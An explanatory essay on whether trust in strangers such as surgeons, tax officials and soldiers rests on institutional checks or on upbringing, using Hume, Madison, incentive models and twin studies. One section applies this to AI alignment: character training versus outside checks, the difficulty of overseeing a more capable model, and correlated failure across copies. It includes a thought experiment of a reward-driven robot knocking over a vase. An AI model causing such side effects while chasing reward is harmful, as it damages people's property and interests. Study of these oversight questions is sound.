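# Why trust in humans rests on institutional checks rather than on confidence in their upbringing

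## What it means to trust an official, a surgeon or a soldier

Societies routinely give strangers the power to do serious harm. A surgeon, for example, has complete control of a patient's body while she is under general anaesthetic and can neither watch nor object. She doesn't know whether his parents were kind or whether he cheated at school, and it would be odd of her to ask.

Surgeons work under several checks, though. In the UK, they need a licence from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors. The GMC's *What is revalidation?* explains that surgeons review their work every year with a trained appraiser, including feedback from patients and colleagues and any complaints, and that every five years the GMC decides whether they can stay licensed. An anaesthetist and nurses are in the room while they operate, and the hospital keeps a record. *The patient and clinician experience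 of informed consent for surgery* (Convie, Carson and colleagues, 2020) notes that the courts now expect doctors to disclose every risk that the particular patient would think material, however unlikely.

A tax official can read a taxpayer's accounts and send a bill that bankrupts a small business. The taxpayer has never met him, but the law fixes the rates, a supervisor can reopen the file and a tribunal can cancel the bill. A soldier at a checkpoint holds a loaded rifle a few feet from people who don't know his name or his family. Orders limit when he may fire, an officer is watching, and a military court can send him to prison.

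One explanation for why people put up with all this is that outside checks make the stranger's character matter less. If a surgeon who operates drunk will probably lose his licence, the patient needs to know less about whether he would do it. Economists, sociologists and lawyers have long worked on versions of this idea. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it up more recently, because they too have to rely on something whose motives they can't read directly. The rival view starts from the fact that people run the checks. Somebody has to report the drunk surgeon and somebody else has to act on the report, so the threat of losing his licence means little if neither of them cares.

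### The basic terms

In the plainest sense, to trust someone is to be willing to rely on them, and they are trustworthy if they deserve it. People often misplace their trust or withhold it when it is deserved. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives an example of each in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009): supposedly canny professionals handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents refused the measles vaccine because they wrongly thought it riskier than measles.

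Many philosophers think trust requires more than reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting someone means being vulnerable to them and counting on them to be both competent and willing, but theories differ on what must motivate that willingness. "Risk-assessment" theories accept any motive, including fear of prison. Annette Baier argued that the motive must be goodwill. She distinguished trust from reliance by how we react to failure. We are disappointed when an alarm clock breaks, but we feel betrayed when a person we trusted lets us down. By that standard, a surgeon who behaves well only because of the GMC is merely reliable. It also follows that, past some threshold, the more we monitor and constrain a person, the less we trust them.

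Part of the dispute over checks is about what "trust" means. Someone who thinks checks produce trust and someone who thinks they replace it could agree on every fact about hospitals. The thin sense of trust, expecting someone to behave well whatever their motive, is more useful for dealing with strangers, since a patient wants first of all to wake up unharmed. The motive starts to matter when the checks lapse, because a surgeon who cares about his patients will keep behaving well after one who only feared being caught has stopped.

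Upbringing is the way family, schooling and culture form a person's values. Character is the set of stable motives and dispositions that upbringing should produce. Medical school is partly upbringing in this sense, because it teaches students how a surgeon behaves as well as how to operate. A patient can therefore learn something from a surgeon's licence about how the surgeon's values were formed, but nothing about the surgeon's family background.

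An institutional check is any arrangement outside a person that makes misconduct harder, less rewarding, more visible or less damaging. Four mechanisms account for most of the effect of these checks.

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify his conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A club treasurer is accountable in this sense when she presents the accounts to members who can vote her out.

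Oversight means that someone who can correct a person's conduct observes and reviews it. For example, a senior surgeon watches a trainee operate and can take over.

Limited power restricts what one person can do alone, and so the harm he can cause. A bank that requires two signatures on a large payment can tolerate one dishonest signatory, as long as the other won't collude.

Repeated interaction means continued dealings in which misconduct now would forfeit future benefits, including reputation. A plumber who wants the next job has a reason to do this one properly. Scientists with valuable discoveries to protect, who mostly choose collaborators from their own organisation, have a similar reason to behave well. In practice, such mechanisms rarely operate alone. *Collaboration Structure and Information Dilemmas in Biotechnology* (1995) attributes the alignment of incentives among these collaborators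 to repeat and future exchange, combined with monitoring and enforcement by third parties.

In all these cases, economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who acts on the principal's behalf the agent. When a surgeon operates, the patient is the principal and the surgeon is her agent. A principal can look for agents who are already well motivated (selection) or reward and punish whoever holds the post (sanction), and hospitals do both.

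### Knowing a person and relying on a role

We say we trust a friend, and we say the same of a surgeon we met ten minutes ago. *AI and Trust*, a 2023 talk by the security writer Bruce Schneier published on Schneier on Security, distinguishes these two kinds of trust. Interpersonal trust is confidence in someone's intentions, while social trust is confidence that a stranger will behave predictably, whatever his intentions are. Schneier says morals and reputation keep people in line where trust is interpersonal, and laws and security technology do so where it is social. A friend or the post office can carry a parcel across town, but only the post office's method can grow into a worldwide delivery network. The drawback is that such systems run on rules, which mostly take little account of context and which build in bias.

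One of Schneier's own examples doesn't quite fit his scheme. He says taxi driving used to be among the most dangerous jobs in the country, and that Uber changed this by keeping driver and passenger under constant surveillance and having them compete for star ratings. But a star rating is a reputation, which his scheme places with trust between friends. Uber made reputation work between people who will probably never meet again. Repeated interaction can therefore support either trust between friends or trust between strangers, depending on whether anyone keeps a record of it.

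In a 1986 study of the American economy between 1840 and 1920, the sociologist Lynne Zucker divided trust more finely, into three kinds. *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism* (Möllering 2005) summarises them. Process-based trust comes from past or expected dealings with a particular party, at first hand or by reputation. Characteristic-based trust comes from social similarity, such as a shared family background or ethnicity. Institutional-based trust comes from formal structures: membership of a profession, bureaucracy, banking and legal regulation. Characteristic-based trust is the closest to trusting an upbringing. A lender who prefers borrowers from families like his own is using background as a rough guide to how they will behave. Zucker argued that institutions became more and more necessary.

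The older sources of trust still matter where institutions are plentiful. *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, 2017), which Zucker co-wrote, used survey data on 392 buyer-seller relationships. Past dealings were more effective at producing trust when uncertainty was high, while similarity was relatively more effective when it was low. Uncertainty made no significant difference to how well institutions produced trust. That last result is only a failure to find an effect, and it concerns firms, so it is weak evidence about surgeons.

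Zucker's work is limited as evidence for checks because it supports the idea that institutions make strangers seem trustworthy to each other, but gives much less support to the idea that fear of penalties does so. The institutions she describes are, as Möllering stresses, systems of shared rules and meanings that let strangers know what to expect of each other, and they don't work mainly by punishment. A patient and an anaesthetist, for example, both know what an operation is and who does what in it. Zucker thought that attaching sanctions to a practice people take for granted might weaken it, since the need for force raises doubts about whether the practice is legitimate.

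### Three claims in one sentence

"We trust surgeons because of the checks on them" can mean at least three things:

1. People in fact trust strangers because they believe that checks are in place.
2. Checks in fact cause strangers to behave well.
3. We ought to rely on checks, more than on judgements of character.

People can trust checks that don't work, and the burdens of a check that works can still outweigh its benefits. Claims that people trust a check, that it works, and that it is worth having therefore each need their own evidence.

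For *Patient and Provider Perspectives on Barriers to Accessing Gynecologic Oncologists* (2020), Weeks, West and colleagues interviewed 16 women in Iowa who had had surgery for ovarian cancer. The women they quote hadn't inspected the checks on their surgeons. One, aged 80, never asked how often the surgeon had done the operation, and supposed that he must be good because her family doctor recommended him. Another drew confidence from the way her surgeon talked, which is a quick judgement about a person. Some of the Czech women in *Using the knife to build the trust?*, a study of cosmetic surgery, trusted the surgeon before they met him because he was a qualified and recognised doctor. Their trust rested mostly on his role, and if they considered checks at all, they vaguely assumed that somebody had made them.

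The Iowa interviews also show how far trust can drift from protection. Weeks and colleagues chose these patients because they had their operations at hospitals without a gynaecological oncologist, the specialist whom US guidelines recommend for most such surgery and whose involvement goes with better survival. None of the 16 reported a referral to one. They were content with a system in which a safeguard had apparently failed them. (They were also the survivors, since the researchers could only telephone women who were still alive. One said she supposed she should recommend her surgeon, since things had turned out all right.)

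In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll that O'Neill cites, 90% of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. She gives such figures little weight. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) observed that people who tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations and are cross about delays. She added that people's behaviour is also poor evidence of trust when they have no alternative.

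To find out whether checks cause good conduct, researchers have to compare how similar people behave with and without them, ideally where chance decides who is checked. What patients say about trust cannot settle the question. Evidence about conduct is hard to get, partly because, as O'Neill points out, untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. A check can also make conduct worse. Her examples include schools that prefer subjects with easier exams and hospitals that concentrate on whatever shortens the waiting list.

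She also emphasizes that reported trust fell over the same decades in which Britain greatly expanded accountability. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because checks might improve conduct and still give lay people nothing they can use to judge it, a possibility she herself acknowledges. The argument also relies on polls that she had told her 2002 audience not to take at face value.

The claim that we *ought* to rely on checks requires facts and a value judgement about how much harm is tolerable and what we should give up to prevent it. Two kinds of evidence bear on the claim. If upbringing predicts adult conduct well, selecting people by upbringing becomes a serious alternative to sanctions. If heavy checking spoils the motives of people who would have behaved well anyway, checks do harm beyond their expense. O'Neill believes it does spoil them, and describes doctors and teachers who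 work defensively, mindful of how their records will look. She bases this on professionals' complaints and has no measurements.

Her deeper objection is that checks lead to a regress. Auditors check the accounts and police investigate the crimes, but someone has to trust the auditors and the police. Möllering sets out two responses from sociology. Susan Shapiro saw a spiral in which every guardian of trust needs a guardian too. Niklas Luhmann saw no such danger, because the public only has to trust that the controls inside a system work. Möllering's own answer is that trust begins where a person stops asking for further safeguards. The regress does seem to show that trust can't rest on checks alone, but not that the last guardian must be a good person, since two guardians can watch each other. However, two dishonest guardians with a common interest can cover for each other, so the case for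 relying on upbringing keeps some of its force.

### The same argument about AI

Unlike the patient, AI developers do the upbringing themselves. They do it through character training, which aims to make a model hold and act on good values, as distinct from outside limits on what it can do. Developers may have people compare the model's answers and adjust it towards the ones those people prefer, or they may train it on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

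In *Alignment is social* (2025), Gillian Hadfield, an economist who taught law for decades, argues that this rests on a false picture of people. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to act as people want, and she thinks human societies solved their own version of the problem without giving everyone the same preferences. In the abstract of her talk of the same title at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, she writes that societies bring individual behaviour into line with shared classifications of what is acceptable, and that they reach those classifications through institutions. She uses "institutions" broadly, to include both courts and a conversation about a coworker who left the milk out.

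Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its training concerned vases. A human worker on the same terms walks around the vase. He can imagine that if he broke it, his employer would deduct the damage from his pay or fire him, and people would think he's an idiot and stop inviting him to parties. Hadfield argues that a written constitution can't supply this kind of check, because open phrases such as "due process" mean little without bodies that settle disputes over them.

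The story is a thought experiment, and someone who believes in upbringing would tell it differently. They would say the worker's parents taught him not to break other people's things, and he never thinks about the damages. Even Hadfield's version assumes a lot about the worker's mind, since he has to foresee what others will think and care about it. So her research programme tries to build "normatively competent" models, which can work out what a given community accepts. She objects to a fixed list of values, but not to shaping the model.

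*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) goes further. It takes from economics the principle that a good contract makes betrayal less worthwhile than performance without making people more trustworthy, and it would treat the components of an AI system the same way, without trying to make them "want" anything. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should have, gives the counterargument about humans: values affect behavior independently of current incentives, because families, peers and media pass them on, and people don't simply readjust to incentives in each generation. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) gives weight to both the individual model and the rules around it, and warns that institutions that make a group of AI agents perform better don't ensure that the group serves a desirable purpose.

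Extending this argument from people to AI assumes that whatever makes checks work on a surgeon is also present in the machine. The prospect of losing his licence deters a surgeon, but it isn't obvious what loss would deter a model. Another surgeon of similar skill can review his work, whereas an AI system may be better at the task than anyone who has to judge it, a difference known as a capability gap. Copying also raises the problem of correlated failure, in which several supposedly separate agents or safeguards fail together because they share a cause. Surgeons have different childhoods, so a bad one affects only one surgeon, but a flaw in a model's training can affect every copy.

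## Theory: how checks can replace knowledge of character

### Knaves and angels

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the philosopher David Hume discussed political writers' rule that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man is a knave who cares only about his private interest. The designer should then arrange the offices so that even a knave benefits from serving the public. Otherwise, these writers said, people have no protection, because they depend entirely on their rulers' goodwill.

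Hume accepted the rule, but found it strange that it could be sound in politics when it was "false in fact". He attributed this to people being generally more honest in private life than in public life. Honour restrains a man who acts alone, but it restrains him much less in a party, because his own side will approve of whatever helps it and he soon learns to ignore the other side's complaints. Assemblies also decide by majority vote, so if self-interest sways more than half the members, the whole assembly acts as though none of them cared about the public.

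Alexander Hamilton later took the rule from Hume's essay. James Madison, who campaigned with him for the US Constitution, gave the argument its most famous form. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," Madison wrote in *The Federalist 51* (1788). Since they aren't, he wanted the people in each branch of government to have both the legal power and a personal motive to resist the other branches, so that one man's ambition would hold back another's. Rival interests would make up for what he called "the defect of better motives". He regarded elections as the main control on government and these rivalries between branches as an extra precaution.

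Neither man thought all politicians were venal. As Law & Liberty's *The Rational Federalist* points out, they wanted a government that could survive tolerably well when venal people happened to be in charge.

Thomas Jefferson took suspicion further in his response to the Alien and Sedition Acts. Congress passed these in 1798, allowing the president to expel foreigners on mere suspicion and restricting what people could publish about the government. Jefferson, then vice president, was the main author of the protest that Kentucky's legislature adopted that November, according to the Kentucky Historical Society's *Kentucky Resolutions*. The final text, which the American Battlefield Trust's *Kentucky Resolutions* reproduces, states that "free government is founded in jealousy and not in confidence", where "jealousy" means watchful suspicion. In both the final text and Jefferson's own fair copy,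 the remedy is to bind officials with "the chains of the constitution". He warned in particular against confidence in "the men of our choice". Voters had elected the Congress that passed the Acts, so in Jefferson's view even a free choice of rulers was no reason to relax the limits on them.

Yet Madison told the Virginia convention in June 1788 that if the people had no virtue, no theoretical checks and no form of government could make them secure. He complained that critics of the Constitution assumed Congress would do every mischief it could. He thought its members were about as likely to do their duty as to neglect it, and he relied on the people having enough virtue and intelligence to choose good men.

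Madison's two positions are compatible. He told the convention that he placed his confidence in the voters and didn't depend on the rulers' virtue. In *The Federalist #57*, he wrote that a society should first find wise and virtuous rulers, then take precautions to keep them virtuous. Jefferson told John Adams in a letter that he also hoped elections would bring men of talent and virtue into office. Both men wanted selection and sanction together. They leave open how much of one a society needs when it has plenty of the other, a question that a little algebra helps answer.

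### One temptation

Suppose that an agent could gain g by cheating. The checks catch a cheat with probability p, and he then loses F, which might be a fine, his job or his good name. Whether or not anyone catches him, cheating also has a moral cost to him, m, such as guilt. He stays honest if

m + pF ≥ g

Suppose a clerk who awards contracts for a council could get a kickback worth 10, but guilt would offset 3 of that. If audits catch one cheat in five and the penalty is 35, the expected penalty is 7, which is just enough to keep her honest. At the same audit rate, a clerk with no conscience would need a penalty of 50, while one whose guilt would offset the full 10 would need no audits. Upbringing and checks are substitutes in this sense, because each unit of conscience reduces the expected penalty needed by one unit.

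The council usually doesn't know how much conscience a particular clerk has. Suppose that m varies among its clerks from 0 to 12. Without checks, only clerks with an m of at least 10 stay honest. With an expected penalty of 7, those with an m of at least 3 do. Once the expected penalty reaches 10, all of them stay honest, and the council gains nothing by learning about their upbringing. In algebraic form, Hume's rule is to set pF at least as high as g, so that even a knave stays honest. Below that level, it still helps to know a clerk's character, and it helps more as the checks get weaker.

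Conscience can also encourage wrongdoing. A party loyalist may feel proud of rigging a contract for the cause. In that case m is negative, and the expected penalty has to exceed the whole gain to deter him. In these terms, Hume's remark about parties means that m depends on a person's company as well as his upbringing.

People often behave well because of both their character and the checks on them. The political theorist Russell Hardin (2004) described a small, close society in which people cooperate out of moral commitment and also because free-riders suffer for it. He called such cooperation over-determined, since either motive might have been enough. Someone who sees only that a surgeon behaves well can't tell how much of that is due to the surgeon's character and how much to the regulator.

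Oversight mostly raises p, and accountability provides F. Limits on power reduce the other side of the inequality, the possible gain from corruption. If the council caps the contracts that a clerk can award alone, so that the largest possible kickback is 4, a clerk with an m of 3 needs an expected penalty of only 1. Søreide and Rose-Ackerman (2017) observe in *Corruption in State Administration* that corruption can arise in any bureaucracy with the authority to hand out benefits and impose costs. Taking away some of that authority removes the temptation it created, but also any good the official was doing with it.

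A cap also limits the harm if the clerk cheats anyway, which is a separate advantage because the agent's gain and the victim's loss can be very different sizes. A surgeon who operates drunk gains almost nothing and may kill someone. Fines and dismissal only deter an agent who cares about them, but a clerk who can't sign for more than 1,000 pounds can't give away a million, even if she doesn't care about prison.

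The algebra assumes that people weigh their chances calmly and know roughly what p is, which is doubtful for a drunk surgeon. It also treats conscience as fixed. If audits make the clerk care less about honesty, as some laboratory experiments on control suggest, then raising p will reduce dishonesty by less than the inequality implies and could even increase it.

### The value of keeping the job

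For many agents the main penalty is losing a good position. Suppose that an agent earns v per period more than he could in his next-best job, and that a pound next period is worth δ of a pound to him now, where δ is between 0 and 1. The future of the job is then worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1−δ). If cheating puts all of that at risk with probability p, and we leave conscience aside, he stays honest if

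g ≤ pδv/(1−δ)

With v = 10, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.2, the future of the job is worth 90, so a one-in-five chance of losing it outweighs any temptation up to 18. The limit is the same for an agent who plans to cheat in every period until someone catches him. The next table shows the effect of changing one parameter at a time.

| Case | v | δ | p | Largest temptation he resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 |
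| Twice the chance of detection | 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 36 |
| An impatient agent | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| The last period | no future pay | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

Patience makes a large difference. δ also falls when the job might end for some other reason. A clerk whose office will probably close next year has less to lose, however patient she is.

In the last period the limit is zero, because an official who retires tomorrow has no future pay to lose. If we put conscience back in, he resists temptations up to m + 18 in mid-career but only up to m on his last day. We should therefore expect character to matter most when officials are about to leave. Research by Besley and Case, cited in *Accountability and representation in repeated elections with uncertain policy constraints* (Meirowitz, 2003), gives this some support. US state governors whom term limits barred from standing again tended to shirk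 in fiscal policy compared with those who could stand.

Employers can postpone the last period, when an employee has nothing left to lose, by deferring part of his reward. Under Britain's older corruption laws, an official could lose his pension rights on a second conviction, according to the legal reference site FindLaw. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9* (2017) that it is efficient to reward politicians later too, so that they always have something to lose. He also shows that voters can demand too much. A politician won't sacrifice more to please them than the discounted value of staying in office, so if they demand more, he will comply less often.

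The classic version of this argument concerns the police. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Gary Becker and George Stigler asked how to pay enforcers whom offenders might bribe. Ben Olken's *Corruption Lecture* (2017), for economics students at MIT, sets out their model. An officer who takes a bribe b keeps both the bribe and his job if he isn't caught. If he is caught, he loses both and earns only the wage he could get elsewhere. The model leaves out conscience, so he is indifferent between honesty and bribery when his pay exceeds that outside wage by b(1−p)/p, where p is the probability of detection. For a bribe of 10, the extra pay has to be 40 if the probability is one in five, but only 10 if it is one in two.

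Taxpayers may wonder why police officers should be paid so much. Becker and Stigler suggested charging recruits an entry fee equal to the extra pay, so that over the whole job they earn only the market wage. Audits are expensive, and with large enough fees the state could apparently make them as rare as it liked and still deter bribery. But as Olken points out, a state that collects high entry fees has a reason to sack officers without cause.

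Hardin's account of trust in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), which he calls "encapsulated interest", rests on this kind of reasoning. I trust you because you value our relationship and want it to continue, which gives you a reason to take my interests into account. In the algebra, v is what the relationship is worth to you and δ is how much you care about its future. Hardin requires only that you want to keep dealing with me, not the goodwill that Baier requires.

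Hardin's account has two limits. The first is certainty. Someone who holds a gun to another person's head can be sure of obedience, and Hardin thought that this much certainty makes trust irrelevant, as Farrell (2004) reports in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*. The second is the lack of a continuing relationship, as when a patient has her appendix out once and has no further dealings with the surgeon. But the surgeon values his relationship with the hospital, which will hear about it if he harms her, so he takes her interests into account only because someone else keeps a record.

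### The case for choosing good people

A principal who can find agents with a high m needs far fewer of these checks. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) that elections do more to find such people than to punish those who perform badly. By election day a voter can no longer change how the incumbent governed, so a sensible voter picks whoever will do better from now on. She treats a bad record only as evidence about what sort of politician the incumbent is. If she still thinks he is the better candidate, she will vote for him even after a poor term, and he knows it, so her threat to punish him isn't credible.

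According to Fearon, selection is the more plausible account when voters believe they can hardly see what politicians do or judge whether it serves the public, and when candidates really differ in ways that voters can partly detect. These conditions are hard to combine, because voters who can't judge what a politician does have to judge what he is like. People can know a lot about a neighbour's honesty without seeing her tax return, but it is harder to judge a candidate's character from campaign advertisements.

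Meirowitz built a model to challenge the conclusion, and it shows that poor information alone doesn't defeat sanctions. In the model, two long-lived parties want different things, and only the party in office knows what is feasible, for instance how much privacy the country must give up for a given gain in security. Voters do better by making re-election depend on policy than by always electing the party they prefer, because this gives them partial control of both parties. They can get full control if they re-elect a party with some probability that depends on its policy, but it is hard to picture an electorate coordinating on a lottery, so the partial result is more useful.

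Selection and sanction can also coincide. If bad politicians are the ones who shirk when they can, voting out shirkers both punishes them and improves the pool. But strong incentives can hide the differences that selection relies on. When office is valuable enough, mediocre politicians imitate good ones, everybody wins re-election, and voters learn little about anybody. Similarly, good and bad surgeons behave alike in a hospital with strict checks, so if the hospital later relaxes the checks, it won't know which surgeons to worry about.

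In *Principled Agents?*, the economist Timothy Besley accepts much of his colleagues' pessimism about self-interested politicians but thinks it goes too far, because institutions can be good at selecting people for their motives as well as their competence. On this view, the quality of the people in office depends partly on the rules for how they get there.

Jane Mansbridge, a political theorist at Harvard, has made the fullest case for choosing agents carefully and then mostly leaving them alone. *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* (2005) argues that this is more efficient when agents already want, for their own reasons, roughly what the principal wants, and the principal has good information about those reasons. Mansbridge calls such a representative "gyroscopic" because he steers by his own convictions. Voters change the legislature by electing him, without changing his behaviour.

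Mansbridge also lists ways that tight control does harm. Officials fill in forms so that someone can later reconstruct each decision, which leaves them less time for their work. Negotiators who bargain in public try to impress their audience. Elections tempt politicians towards whatever brings benefits before the next vote, and a gruelling campaign favours people who badly want to win. This last point is the most damaging to the simple model, because it means a check can lower the average m of the people it applies to by changing who seeks the position.

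In a 2008 working paper, *A "Selection Model" of Political Representation*, Mansbridge says selection is efficient when the agent is hard to monitor, faces decisions that nobody can predict and has to act flexibly. Surgeons and soldiers on patrol fit this description quite well. In the published 2009 article, she adds that the two kinds of motivation are always mixed. She has never proposed abolishing sanctions, and she wants a small amount of monitoring to stop a system based on good motives from unravelling. She likes the "fire alarm" approach of the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz, which relies on citizens to complain when something goes wrong rather than on continuous monitoring.

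Mansbridge's argument depends on how honest officials are to begin with. In *Against Accountability* (2010), she accepts that relatively corrupt regimes need citizens to monitor and punish officials, and would lighten the checks only where corruption is low. But if British civil servants are honest partly because of checks that earlier governments set up, relaxing the checks could weaken the honesty that made relaxing them look safe. Mansbridge avoids this problem by assuming that officials are honest for reasons independent of the checks, but a government can't easily tell whether that is true of its own civil service.

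In the clerk example, Mansbridge is thinking of people with an m of about 8 who face a temptation of 10, so an expected penalty of 2 is enough. Becker and Stigler allow for an m of 0. Both sides can accept the inequality and still disagree about how much conscience varies and how well an employer can judge it in advance.

### Who guards the guards

Both p and F depend on other people. The same kind of inequality applies to an inspector, with her own conscience, chance of discovery and temptation. Her temptation grows with the penalty she can impose, because a surgeon who stands to lose 50 would pay her up to 50 to look away. A harsher penalty therefore makes his bribe more tempting to her, even as it gives him more reason to behave. If she takes the bribe, the penalty deters him less than its stated size suggests.

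Paying inspectors according to how many offenders they detect causes a different problem. The paper *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* argues that they may not monitor intensively, because strong deterrence would leave fewer offenders to detect and so reduce their income. They also gain by accusing the innocent.

In *The Federalist 51*, Madison answered the regress by having officials of equal standing watch each other. He wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and not to depend on them for their pay. He made an exception for appointing judges, because they need special qualifications and, with permanent posts, soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. He also relied on size, because he thought a majority in a large country with many interests and sects could seldom combine for an unjust purpose.

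These conditions matter because guards can collude. Suppose each of three guards would take a bribe with probability 0.3. If their decisions are independent, all three will take it 2.7% of the time. If they belong to the same party or have the same paymaster, the figure could be close to 30%, and the second and third guards add almost no protection. Madison's rules on appointments and pay are meant to keep the guards independent. Parties undermine that independence, for the reason Hume gave.

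Hume himself considered a guard that nobody outside could restrain, the House of Commons. It controlled the money, and he thought it could have taken over the rest of the constitution whenever it liked. It didn't, because that would have been against the interests of most of its members. The Crown had many jobs to give out, and with the help of "the honest and disinterested part of the house" it could always win the votes that mattered. Hume's opponents called this patronage corruption, and he conceded that they could call it whatever they liked. Although Hume argued for planning as if everyone were a knave, his example depended on some members being honest.

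Olken's lecture contains a simple model of why checks might be necessary. Let c be the share of officials who are corrupt and b the size of the bribe, and suppose that the chance of detection is 1−c, because corrupt colleagues don't report anyone. An official then takes the bribe if his extra pay is less than b × c/(1−c). When the extra pay equals the bribe, he gains from taking it only if more than half of his colleagues are corrupt. Two offices with identical rules and pay can therefore settle at opposite extremes, and a temporary crackdown that moves an office from 60% corrupt to 40% can have a permanent effect.

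Either conscience or checks can thus keep a single clerk honest, but in the office as a whole each can depend on the other. The audit that makes her character irrelevant works only if enough other people do their jobs, whether from conscience or because someone is watching them too. Madison's remark to the Virginia convention is reasonable if we read it this way. A society can do without virtue in every official, but it needs enough people who will report a crime or vote out a crook even when they gain little by doing so.

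### Rules with gaps

To pay or punish an agent by results, a principal has to write down in advance what she wants and verify afterwards whether she got it, and often she can't. A company that hires a researcher to develop a new technology can't describe the invention before it exists. A surgeon may open a patient up and find something that no scan showed. If nobody has said what the agent should do in such a situation, then strictly speaking he can't break a rule, and the expected penalty is zero.

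One reply is that a check can work without a complete list of offences. Courts judge surgeons after the event by a general standard of reasonable care, and a forum of the kind Mark Bovens describes can ask for an explanation of conduct that nobody foresaw. A contract can also name the person who decides when something unexpected happens, or forbid the agent to act outside familiar cases without permission. These devices all help, but they shift reliance from the agent's character to the judgement of whoever decides the cases the rules don't cover.

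Madison made his remark about virtue while defending the federal courts against critics who feared that the Supreme Court would reopen the findings of juries. The draft Constitution let Congress make "regulations" about appeals, and Madison replied that Congress could use that power to remove every inconvenience. He said it would do so if its members were worthy of the people's trust, and he thought they were. He admitted that more careful drafting might have met some of the objections. Madison had argued for checks in *The Federalist 51*, but where the text did not settle the matter, he appealed to character.

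The Kentucky Resolutions address the same gap differently. They argue that because the Constitution didn't make the federal government the final judge of its own powers, each state may judge for itself when that government has exceeded them. Kentucky's House passed the resolutions with one vote against, and its Senate passed them unanimously. But according to the Kentucky Historical Society, only Virginia supported the idea with a similar statement. A rule about who interprets the rules also needs agreement, which this one lacked outside Kentucky and Virginia.

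Gaps are therefore good evidence for Mansbridge's claim that selection suits unpredictable work. Character matters most in these gaps when the stakes are high and review would come too late, as in an operating theatre or at a checkpoint. When a mistake can be reviewed the next morning and reversed, that review removes much of the need to rely on character.

### Work that nobody measures

Even a well-drafted rule can distort conduct if it covers only part of the job. Older economic models of incentives focused on luck. If pay depends on a noisy measure of output, the worker bears a risk, and the employer has to compensate him for it. In the standard model, this compensation is ½rα²σ², where r is his dislike of risk, α is how strongly pay depends on the measure and σ² is the amount of noise. Under these models, an accurate measure should justify strong incentives, yet many firms with decent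 measures pay fixed wages.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why rewarding one part of a job can harm the others. Most jobs have several parts, and an agent's attention is limited. In their main case, how burdensome he finds the work depends on his total effort, so higher pay for one task draws effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, they will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on curiosity, writing and speech. Factory workers whose pay depends on volume may neglect quality or wear out the machines. The harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives should be for every other part that competes with it for attention. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, however good the available measures of performance are.

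The same thing happens with punishment. A hospital that sanctions surgeons for deaths on the operating table gives them a reason to turn away the sickest patients. In the algebra, it has raised pF for one kind of misconduct and made another kind, which nobody records, more attractive. Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* shows a similar problem in politics, where the need for re-election screens and disciplines officials but can also lead them to pander to public opinion and give minorities too little weight. The paper also examines when a society should leave a decision to officials whom nobody can vote out, in which case a good deal depends on who those officials are.

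Holmström and Milgrom still see a use for checks. They suggest dividing up jobs so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure, under strong incentives, and another does the rest. An employer can also restrict what else the agent may do. A salesperson on commission can be allowed to run private errands in working hours, because the commission gives her a reason to get back to work, but a bureaucrat on a fixed salary needs stricter rules about outside business. Such restrictions substitute for rewards, and they are most useful where the work is hardest to assess. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how he went from models narrowly about pay to a view of firms that rely heavily on instruments other than money.

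A fixed wage works only if people will do some work without being rewarded for results, though. Holmström and Milgrom assume they will, because up to a point people don't mind working or even enjoy it. A school that pays flat salaries and gets good lessons is relying on teachers who want to teach well, and it needs some way to find them.

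## Studies of upbringing: how far it predicts adult conduct

Suppose the council that hires clerks to award contracts had a file on every applicant's parents, childhood home and school. Fearon and Mansbridge's case for choosing well-motivated people would be stronger if the council could use these files to predict well who would later take kickbacks.

Researchers have mostly measured antisocial behaviour, a broad term for aggression, rule-breaking and crime, or how generous and honest people are in small experiments. Both are cruder than a measure of kickbacks would be. Researchers also tend to ask whether upbringing changes people, whereas the council wants to know whether it predicts what a particular person will do. The answers can differ because something can affect conduct and still predict individual behaviour poorly.

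### Twins and adopted children

A dishonest father may teach his son to cheat, but the son also inherits half of his father's genes. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of work on children's conduct problems, points out that most observational studies can't fully separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes.

Twins offer a way round this. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike in their conduct, researchers attribute the extra likeness to genes. They then divide the differences between people into three parts: genes, the shared environment (anything else that makes children of one family alike) and the nonshared environment (anything that makes them differ, including luck and errors of measurement). If r₁ is the correlation between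 identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest estimates are

genes = 2(r₁ − r₂)

shared environment = 2r₂ − r₁

nonshared environment = 1 − r₁

*Genetics and Crime* applied this method to police records of cautions and convictions up to the age of 19 in a British group of twins. The correlation was 0.81 for identical twins and 0.61 for fraternal twins, so the formulas give 40% for genes, 41% for the shared environment and 19% for everything else. The study's fuller model gave almost the same figures, but its estimate for the shared environment is very uncertain, with a margin of error from 2% to 70%.

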